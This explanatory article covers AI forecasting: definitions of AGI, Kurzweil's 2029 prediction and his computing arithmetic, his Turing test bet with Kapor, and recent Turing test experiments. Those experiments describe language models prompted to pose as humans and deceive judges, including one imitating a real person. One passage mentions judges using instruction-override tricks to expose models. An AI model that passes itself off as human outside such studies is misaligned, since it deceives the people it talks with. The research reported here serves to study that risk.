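# Forecasts of when AI will surpass human intelligence, including Ray Kurzweil's "12 years" and the 2035 claims

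## What it means for AI to surpass human intelligence, and how to read a dated prediction

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, inventors and heads of companies have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed human intelligence. Two of the best-known predictions come from Ray Kurzweil and Masayoshi Son. Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted human-level AI by 2029, which newspapers reported in 2017 as "12 years". Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted machines far above that level for 2035. Other dates come from surveys of researchers, panels of practised forecasters and mathematical models. They range from years already past to well into the next century.

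Much of that spread arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago and at chess in the 1990s, but hardly anyone concluded that they had surpassed human intelligence overall. Every prediction therefore needs some further standard, and forecasters have chosen very different ones.

### From the Turing test to superintelligence

The oldest benchmark is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a practical replacement for asking whether machines can think. In its three-party form, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. The machine does well if judges pick it about as often as they pick the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a version with five-minute conversations, in which judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5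 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that this fell to 36% without that instruction, and that judges chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Bergen thinks the models won by making mistakes the way people do, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a similar complaint in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), recalling that programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest that staged Turing tests, needed to fake typing errors to fool the judges. So even if a forecaster correctly predicts the year a machine passes, the pass may not prove what it was supposed to.

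Most current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Definitions differ on which people the AI must match. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a well-educated adult and adapted psychological tests of human ability to ten domains; GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten mental faculties. A system above the sample's median in all ten matches at least half the sample, while one at the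 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in it. Either could be called "human level" in a headline, though one might arrive years before the other.

Others define AGI by the work it can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This definition is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter, and it doesn't specify what "most" covers.

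*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that better evidence won't settle whether AI has reached AGI, because definitions of AGI measure different things. The paper tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. One person did all the scoring, so other scorers might differ on the details, but the same systems can clearly be AGI by one published standard and not by another.

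Matching an ordinary adult is also a much lower bar than matching the best specialist in every field at once. Some forecasters call the higher bar Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Superintelligence (ASI) is a higher bar still. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they do worse than one brain in many areas, such as holding a conversation.

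That exclusion points to a difficulty with the highest bar in public predictions, AI that exceeds all humans together. Nobody has a score for humanity's combined intelligence, so there is no agreed way to tell when a machine has exceeded it. "Singularity" is an even looser term. Kurzweil uses it for a point around 2045 when he expects people to multiply their intelligence by merging with AI. The press often uses it for human-level AI, which Kurzweil expects sixteen years earlier.

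Survey researchers have mostly preferred a definition that includes cost. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that outdid surgeons at ten times the price would not count. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore roles such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. They defined full automation of labour as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Some older surveys used HLMI in a weaker sense, to mean machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

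### One technology, two dates

Even people who agree on what counts as surpassing human intelligence can mean different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security.

Suppose a computer scientist and an economist both expect some laboratory to have a system by 2030 that can do most paid intellectual work. The computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030". The economist predicts "no large effect on jobs before 2055", because when American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, and the economist expects a similar delay. A newspaper could present them as an optimist and a sceptic who disagree by 25 years, although they agree about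 the technology. The economist may be wrong about the delay, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and software doesn't require rewiring factories, but that would be a mistake about how fast AI spreads. Differences in wording alone can also separate forecasts by decades, as they have in surveys that asked AI researchers about "tasks" or "occupations".

### The parts of a usable prediction

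A prediction that someone can later score includes an event, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion (a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened).

Few old forecasts have all four. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasting exercises to learn how accurate predictions ten or more years ahead tend to be, but learned little, largely because of how people had stated them. A 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (the figure was about 370). A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well only on IQ tests. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have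 passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it found only two sources, neither with a figure for that exact year, and had to guess.

Ng's proposal shows what a resolution criterion for AGI could look like. A judge designs several days of remote work on an ordinary computer with internet access, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Nobody reveals the tasks beforehand, so developers cannot tune a system to them.

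Any such rule narrows the event, sometimes awkwardly. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on AGI with four conditions, which *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds both too strict and too loose. A system that could do most remote jobs might still fail because the conditions include general robotic skills. But they don't cover long projects or new scientific insight, so a system might also meet all four without being able to do most remote jobs.

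Probability is the part of a prediction that forecasters most often leave out. It matters because, as Muehlhauser points out, someone whose predictions come true half the time has a poor record if they claimed 90% confidence and a very good one if they claimed 50%.

### "By 2035" and "50% by 2035"

Taken literally, "it will happen by 2035" is a claim of near certainty, while "50% by 2035" is one point on a probability distribution. The distribution shows how likely a person thinks the event is in each year, and perhaps includes some chance that it never happens. The year by which the probability reaches 50% is that person's median forecast, though for a group, "median" can also mean the middle one of its members' answers. Two people can have the same median even if one expects the event between 2030 and 2040 and the other between 2027 and 2150. To measure this spread, Grace and colleagues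 collected three points from each respondent, in one version the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. They fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves.

An invented example shows what difference this makes when the date arrives. Anna says a machine will pass Ng's test by the end of 2035. Ben puts the chance at 50% by then, 75% by 2045 and 90% by 2060. At the end of 2035, no machine has passed.

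Anna was wrong. If a machine passes in 2037 she may fairly say that she was close, but her claim was false.

Ben gave this outcome an even chance, so the missed date does not refute him, but he does have to revise his forecast. The half of his probability that lay before 2036 is gone, which leaves the other half. Of those 50 points, 40 fall between 2036 and 2060, so his chance of a pass by 2060 drops from 90% to 40 in 50, or 80%. His new median is 2045, the year by which he had earlier given a pass a 75% chance. His median is now ten years later, though he has not changed his mind about anything. Some shifts like this follow from arithmetic alone, although people tend to suspect an excuse and are sometimes right.

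The miss should still lower a reader's trust in Ben relative to forecasters who thought it more likely. Clara gave only a 5% chance that a machine would pass by 2035, so she rated a miss 95% likely, while Ben rated it 50% likely. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Clara by 95 to 50, a little under two to one. If Ben had said 95% by 2035, the odds against him would be 95 to 5, or nineteen to one. If a machine had passed in 2034, the reader should have favoured Ben, with his actual forecast of 50%, over Clara by ten to one.

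If someone gives a prediction a 50% chance and it fails, that one failure doesn't show that the percentage was wrong, but a run of such failures can be strong evidence that the forecaster's percentages are off. Suppose Ben gives ten unrelated predictions a 50% chance each, and all ten fail. If his percentages were sound, the chance of that was 1 in 1,024.

### Why a hundred forecasts are not a hundred tries

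The calculation assumes that the predictions are unrelated. Suppose ten people each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and it doesn't arrive. All ten have missed, but by their own estimates the chance of that was one half, because they were all predicting the same event. If AGI had arrived, all ten would look far-sighted because of that one outcome.

Spreading the forecasts over different events helps less than one might hope, because people who read the same papers and watch the same product launches tend to err in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what this costs. A set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and the ceiling tends to be very low. In the simplest case $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of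 any two have correlation $r$. Their average is then as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. With $r = 0.5$, a hundred people are worth just under two, and no crowd of any size is worth more than two. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of AI forecasters: when every member sees identical material, averaging their answers removes little of the error, and the remedy is to give each some evidence that the others lack.

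Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, so they read the common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. This seems too generous, because the same news may have moved all of them. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led many survey respondents and forecasters to shorten their estimates, and prediction markets often jump after a major new model. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about company forecasts, because the firms that spend most on AI also tend to name the earliest dates, and the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other.

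Predicted dates for AI surpassing human intelligence rest on different kinds of evidence. Public statements show what people close to the technology, who often have a financial stake in it, are willing to say. Surveys show how opinion varies among researchers who know the subject but have no particular training in prediction. Forecasting panels and platforms show what people with good records on short-term questions conclude, though that skill may not carry over to an event without precedent. Models that calculate an arrival date show which assumptions the date depends on, and in some of them a modest change to one biological estimate moves the date by decades. Records of past predictions show how often such forecasts have come true, at least when they were stated clearly enough to check.

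## Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, reported in 2017 as "12 years"

Since 1999, Kurzweil has given 2029 as the year for human-level AI. Journalists tend to convert that date into the number of years remaining, so newspapers reported "15 years" in 2014 and "12 years" in 2017, although his date had not changed.

### From a range to a single year

In a 2017 conversation, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil recalled that his 1989 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, predicted a machine that could pass the Turing test between the early 2020s and the late 2030s. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, narrowed this to 2029. That year is close to the middle of the earlier range and easier to remember, but the range showed how unsure he was, and he gave no probability for 2029.

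Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, repeated the forecast a little more loosely, as "by the end of the 2020s". In a March 2017 interview at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, he said that computers would have human-level intelligence by 2029. BGR published *Ray Kurzweil predicts computers will be as smart as humans in 12 years* (2017) on 16 March. At the Council's event the same year, the host, Nicholas Thompson of *Wired*, asked when a phone would be able to conduct the interview, then did the same sum and joked that this left "12 more years" of such work.

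Kurzweil likes to contrast his fixed date with expert opinion that has moved towards it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Stanford had held a conference in response to his 1999 book, where the consensus was hundreds of years and a quarter of the experts thought it would never happen. He said the consensus was 50 years at a Dartmouth anniversary meeting in 2006, when his own estimate was 23, and 20 to 30 years at a recent meeting in Asilomar, California, when his was 13. His accounts vary. In a Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the Stanford average at a hundred years and said that everybody there had agreed it would happen. Expert forecasts have become shorter, but his recollections are weak evidence of how much.

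### How 2029 became confused with 2045

Some of the 2017 coverage also confused human-level AI with the singularity. BGR called the arrival of human-level computers "the Singularity" and added that Kurzweil had previously said it might come as soon as 2045. This made his forecasts of two different events look like a single forecast that he had moved up by 16 years. Futurism first reported that he expected the singularity by 2029, and later corrected this in an editor's note.

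The corrected article quotes a message from Kurzweil that gives separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity. He expects an AI to pass a valid Turing test in 2029, and treats this as reaching human levels of intelligence. He expects people to start connecting their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He keeps 2045 as the date of the singularity, and expects merging with AI to increase effective intelligence a billionfold.

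Even after the correction, Futurism explained the singularity as the point when technology leads to machines smarter than humans. If the word meant only that, the original report would have been roughly right, because Kurzweil thinks a computer that reaches human level will quickly surpass it.

The 2045 date also depends on a choice of threshold. Kurzweil picked it because he calculated that the machine intelligence built in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, questions the need for so high a threshold in its analysis *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. By the same calculation, the world would be building computing power equal to all living human brains every year by the early 2030s, which would presumably be disruptive enough. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares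 one year's hardware production with the whole stock of human brains, though it doubts that this changes the result much. So 2045 is a much less definite date than 2029, which at least refers to a test that somebody could hold.

### His position at Google

Many of the 2017 reports introduced Kurzweil as Google's director of engineering, which made the prediction sound like inside information. Google hired him in December 2012 as a director of engineering, a title many people there hold. The Council on Foreign Relations introduced him as the head of a team working on machine intelligence and natural language understanding. He said the team had created Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails.

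By the time of Kurzweil's 2024 book, his publisher was describing him as a Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google, but the forecast is his own. He had published the 2029 date 13 years before he joined the company, and he was not speaking for Google when he repeated it.

### Why he expects human-level machines

Kurzweil starts from the price-performance of computing (calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar), which has grown roughly exponentially for more than a century. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs and projects the year in which an affordable machine will match it. He argues that the software will arrive soon after the hardware, because scientists will have learned enough about the brain to copy how it works.

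Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained why he expects the growth to continue. Better computers help engineers design the next generation, so progress feeds on itself. He put this into a small model. Let $V$ be the computing power a dollar buys and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that $V$ is proportional to $W$, and that $W$ grows at a rate proportional to $V$. Then

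$$\frac{dV}{dt} = kV, \qquad V = V_0 e^{kt},$$

which is ordinary exponential growth. He next supposes that spending on computing, $N$, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to $N \times V$. Now $dV/dt = kNV$, so the growth rate itself keeps rising and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The mathematics is fine, but the model's exponential growth follows from the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, the same computers would yield less new knowledge and growth would be slower. The argument therefore depends on the historical record, and the model mostly describes a pattern that Kurzweil had already seen in the data.

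### How much computing does a brain do?

The 2001 estimate takes three numbers and multiplies them. Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

calculations per second, or 20 million billion. He gave the same total in Edge's *The Singularity*. In a 1999 article, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, the figure is 20 billion, a million times lower, presumably because a "million" dropped out somewhere between the interview and the page.

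By 2005 Kurzweil was using a different method. He took regions of the brain whose function engineers had already imitated in software, worked out how much computing the imitation needed, and scaled up to the whole brain. One such estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina. Software that locates sounds needed about $10^{11}$ calculations per second, and the brain uses at least a thousandth of its neurons for that task, which suggests around $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum pointed to $10^{15}$. Kurzweil adopted $10^{16}$ to be cautious. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, with all its memories, might take $10^{19}$, because engineers would have to reproduce the behaviour of individual neurons.

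In the 2024 Science Friday interview, he said that matching human beings would take "about a trillion calculations per second". That figure, $10^{12}$, is one ten-thousandth of the one he adopted in 2005. He did not mention revising the estimate, and the difference may come from the units.

### Checking the arithmetic

In that interview Kurzweil said that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and that the latest figure was 135 billion, an increase of 75 quadrillion times. But 135 billion divided by 0.000007 is about 19 quadrillion. An increase of 75 quadrillion times would require a latest figure of 525 billion, so he may have mixed up two machines.

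The difference between a gain of 75 quadrillion and one of 19 quadrillion has little effect on the doubling time, since a factor of four is only two doublings. The larger gain is about 56 doublings, because $2^{56}$ is roughly $7.2 \times 10^{16}$. The chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book runs from 1939 to 2023, and 56 doublings in 84 years is one every 18 months. The smaller gain is 54 doublings, or one every 18.6 months.

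Suppose the 135 billion refers to 2023 and price-performance goes on doubling every 18 months. Four more doublings by 2029 bring it to

$$135 \text{ billion} \times 2^{4} \approx 2.2 \text{ trillion}$$

calculations per second per dollar. It passes one trillion in 2027. If the 135 billion refers to 2024, it passes one trillion in 2028 and reaches about 1.4 trillion in 2029. Either way Kurzweil is right that his chart gets to a trillion by his date.

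The chart shows calculations per second for each dollar, but he gave the requirement for human-level AI only as calculations per second. If a trillion is the total for one brain, seven dollars' worth of 2023 hardware was enough, and computers reached that level long ago. If he meant a trillion per dollar, a 1,000-dollar machine would perform $10^{15}$ calculations per second, which is at the top of the range he got from brain regions in 2005 but a tenth of the figure he adopted. The second reading is the more charitable one, and the only one that connects a trillion to 2029.

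For each of his estimates, the table assumes 135 billion calculations per second per dollar in 2023, doubling every 18 months.

| Calculations per second | Where the estimate comes from | Cost in 2023 | When 1,000 dollars buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ | 2024 interview, read as a total | 7 dollars | about 2012 |
| $10^{14}$ | 2005, lower estimates from brain regions | 740 dollars | about 2022 |
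| $10^{15}$ | 2005, higher estimate from brain regions | 7,400 dollars | about 2027 |
| $10^{16}$ | 2005, the figure he adopted | 74,000 dollars | about 2032 |
| $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 2001, neurons and connections | 148,000 dollars | about 2034 |
| $10^{19}$ | 2005, copying a particular mind | 74 million dollars | about 2047 |

These numbers are all Kurzweil's, and they put the crossing anywhere from 2012 to 2047. The date depends as much on the assumed budget as on the estimate for the brain. An intelligent machine doesn't have to cost 1,000 dollars, and a large company could have afforded the hardware in any of the first five rows in 2023.

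Kurzweil anticipated the objection that nobody knows the brain's computing power very precisely. In 2005 he replied that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and one a million times too low by about 15. Exponential growth does limit the delay caused by a large error, but his figures assume that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If computing power instead doubled every 18 months, a thousandfold increase would require ten doublings and take 15 years, and a millionfold increase would take 30.

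### Has the trend kept up?

Computing power per dollar has come to double more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He reported that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001, when he was writing. He stressed that the line on his logarithmic chart bent upwards. In 2005 he again gave the doubling time as about a year.

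In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says computing power per dollar doubles about every 16 months. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied it by about 262,000, some 23 times more. At the 16-month pace, making up the difference takes about six years. On the radio in the summer of 2024, he described the chart of this growth as "an absolutely straight line".

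The exponential growth Kurzweil predicted has continued, but its acceleration has not. He wrote in 2024 that everything was on schedule, although the hardware was six years late measured against his 2005 growth rate. He was able to leave the 2029 date unchanged because it had never depended very tightly on the hardware.

An older objection was that exponential growth always runs out, as when rabbits released in Australia multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil accepted this for any single technology. Each one follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and he expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019. But he claimed that a new technology takes over each time, as transistors had from vacuum tubes. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next and thought computation would not reach its physical limits this century. The price-performance of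 computing kept rising after 2019, so on this point he has done better than those who expected growth to end when transistors stopped shrinking.

His case for extending the law to technology in general is weaker. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of picking examples that fit and leaving out the many technologies that don't. Microprocessor clock speed, one of the series he plotted, has risen little since about 2005. This is a side issue for the 2029 forecast, which needs only cheaper computing, but it matters more for Kurzweil's expectation that understanding of the brain would also grow exponentially.

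### Does software follow hardware?

In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence, and he told Edge that people disputed his claims about software more than those about hardware.

Kurzweil's 2005 timetable shows how much the 2029 date depends on software. He expected supercomputers to have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers to have it by 2020. He thought effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. His price-performance chart gives only the hardware dates, and the remaining years until 2029 are an estimate of how long it takes to work out what the brain is doing. The fastest supercomputer passed $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2011, slightly later than he expected, but nobody knew how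 to make it think like a person.

Kurzweil supported the software estimate by pointing to other exponential trends. He said that brain scanner resolution and the amount of data about the brain were both doubling every year, and that researchers were quickly turning such data into working models of individual regions. AI Impacts notes that he showed understanding was growing fast in some sense, but never measured it in years or compared it with the hardware, so his argument didn't show whether that understanding would arrive in time. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and others disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially at all. They seem right about this, because a scan with twice the resolution contains more data but may not help scientists understand the brain any better.

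Later developments in AI supported Kurzweil's date more than his argument for it. The large language models of the 2020s are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, that learned from huge quantities of text. Nobody built them by scanning a brain and copying its design, the route he had called the most compelling. But in the 2001 essay he also suggested, more briefly than brain scanning, that researchers could train massive neural networks to understand language and then have the machines read all the world's literature. This is roughly what AI companies later did. He expected computers to be reading with understanding by the second decade of the century.

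Cheaper hardware also helped with software in a way the critics had underrated. It let researchers train much larger networks, which could do things that nobody had programmed into them. This makes the step from hardware to software more plausible than it looked in 2005, but it also makes the brain estimate less relevant. That estimate is of the computing needed to *run* a mind. Training a network takes far more computing than running it once, and we can't work out how much more from the speed of a brain.

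### The same date for a harder event

Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date, but the event he predicts has become more demanding. In 1999 and 2005, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test. He has always insisted on a "valid" test, and his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has stricter rules than most, but the machine could still pass by imitating quite an ordinary person.

In the 2024 interview, Kurzweil described his 1999 prediction as covering both the Turing test and AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". His 2024 book says that a machine able to pass the test will have to hide much of its ability, since solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. He expects it to be far beyond the best humans in most fields by the time it passes. He has since described AGI as a machine that is an expert in every field at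 once, which no human has ever been. That definition is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and requires far more than the ability to chat like a typical adult.

Kurzweil's stricter definition of human-level AI is to his credit in one respect, because predicting a harder event by the same date is bolder. In 2024 he said it would probably happen before 2029, though he saw no reason to change the year. But after naming the same year for so long, he may also favor a definition that keeps that year in the future. Some people think AI has already reached human level by looser definitions, which would make 2029 too late.

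In June 2026 Kurzweil still predicted human-level AI by 2029, which was then about three years away instead of the "12 years" reported in 2017. A machine that met his 1999 description of human-level AI could still fall well short of his current one.

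## How Kurzweil's prediction can be tested: the Turing test bet and his earlier record

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the two spent months negotiating what would count as a pass. His 1999 book made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and 2019, which other people have since graded.

### The bet with Kapor

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) made the first wager on Long Bets, a site where the Long Now Foundation registers bets about distant events. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

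Kapor argued that people have bodies, and that what they perceive and feel shapes what they think and talk about. Because a machine lacks these experiences, he expected a determined judge to expose it by asking about them. Kurzweil gave his usual answer, summarised in *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), that reverse-engineering the brain would lead to programs able to think like a human.

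### Twenty-four hours of interviews

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Kurzweil and Kapor (or people they nominate) sit on a committee with a third member whom they choose together. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who must be strangers to the judges. In each trial, every judge chats by text with the computer and each of the foils for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the foils may invent their life histories.

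The computer then has to clear two thresholds. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils. The second threshold can be the harder one, as in this invented result:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
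| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the computer fools judges 1 and 2, which meets the first threshold. It still fails because its median rank matches that of only one foil.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail. Suppose the judges cannot tell the candidates apart at all, so they rank them at random and again call the lowest one the machine. Half the time the computer gets a median rank of 3 or 4, which is always enough. It can also get through with a median of 2 if no more than one foil has a higher median, and the chance of that combination is 1 in 16. Its chance of passing a trial is therefore

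$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{16}=\frac{9}{16}\approx 56\%.$$

The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. Read literally, they seem to require only one pass, in which case the perfect imitator would succeed in 92% of three-trial sessions. If the committee insisted on all three, the imitator would succeed in only 18%, so a disagreement over this point could decide the bet.

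Kurzweil can also have more than one attempt. Any committee member may call an early session by raising the money for it, though the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before a final one in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have held a session under these rules. In May 2026, when La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported on his forecast, Kurzweil still treated the test as a future event.

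Forecasters favoured Kurzweil in 2025, though they disagreed about how strongly. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, covers this exact bet, and by October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. That November, the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two more markets on the outcome, at 52% and 55%.

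The 85% looks high beside another Metaculus question, which asked when an AI would first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. The median forecast was May 2029, which puts the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 only a little above one half. That question used a different test and drew fewer forecasters, but the bet's test is also long and adversarial. All these figures are at least a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

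### The 2014 claim that Kurzweil rejected

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats while posing as a 13-year-old boy with English as a second language. The organisers had set the threshold at 30%, a figure from Turing's 1950 paper. But Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that Turing gave this figure as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as his criterion for passing.

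People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning the bet, and he replied that the congratulations were premature. He objected that the boy's age and poor English in effect restricted the conversation, and that five minutes was short enough for naive judges to be fooled. When he tried the chatbot himself and asked how many marbles were in three boxes of two, it answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number.

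Kurzweil had good reason to accept the result, so his refusal counts in his favour. It was also consistent with his 2005 book, which predicted that early claims of success would be debunked by knowledgeable observers, probably including himself. He wrote that the real threshold would be long past by the time most people agreed that a machine had passed.

### How language models do in shorter tests

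Language models have since done far better than Goostman, under stricter conditions. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the five-minute experiments in which judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time, along with a longer follow-up. In the five-minute version, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as judge and as human witness. The typical game had only eight messages.

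The students were harder to fool than the online group, perhaps because they could ask about campus life and current slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the online group. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, also instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, was picked as the human 45% of the time by students and 65% of the time by the online group.

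Jones and Bergen then tripled the time limit to fifteen minutes and ran 396 games with 205 new online participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they tested GPT-5 instead, and judges took it for the human 59% of the time. The figure for GPT-4.5 with online judges had been 76%, but both the model and the time limit had changed. LLaMa was tested at both lengths, and online judges picked it as the human 65% of the time in the short games and 56% in the long ones. With about 150 games at each length, that difference could be chance. Extra time may help judges a little, but fifteen minutes was not enough for them to identify either model reliably.

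The conversations are also evidence against Kapor's argument. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models learned from a lot of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for overriding a model's instructions. Kapor may still be right that a machine cannot have these experiences, but it can apparently pass as human in a short chat without them.

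Kapor's better hope is that the judges he helps to choose will be harder to fool than these were. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for AI, objects that fooling members of the public doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge (Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*). Jones and Bergen found that judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, did no better. But they didn't recruit experts, pay for correct answers or let judges practise with feedback, and they list tests of an hour or more as future work. A judge in the bet would have two hours alone with each candidate, at least 24 times as long as in the original experiments.

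The conversations did contain signs of AI that a better judge could detect. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked it which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The original judges had been right on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI-writing detector, was right on 89%, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 on 78%. Claude's score fell from 96% to 59% when the AI witness was playing a character, so it was open to much the same deception as people were.

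A judge in the bet couldn't use such a detector, because the rules exclude anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, and they count an external computer as enhancement. Judges might learn from old transcripts what to look for, but nobody has shown that people can pick up the statistical patterns that GPTZero uses. Hager and colleagues also didn't find that longer conversations were simply easier to classify. But their chats all ended within five minutes, and a machine has many more chances to contradict itself in two hours.

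Some judges have had a different advantage because they knew the person the machine was imitating. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that impersonated a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages, and invited friends and colleagues to chat for up to ten minutes. The judges picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend of that person competed with the system to give the better impersonation, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. The study was so small that either result could be luck. But it suggests that judges can miss the machine even when they know the person it is imitating, and the judges in the bet won't have that advantage.

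### Would a pass show human-level intelligence?

Kurzweil thinks that passing a Turing test would show human-level intelligence if the rules are right, and his position is strongest for a long test. In two hours, a judge can teach a candidate an invented game and then play it, or ask for a story and keep changing the plot. It is hard to see how a machine could do this with only a few conversational tricks.

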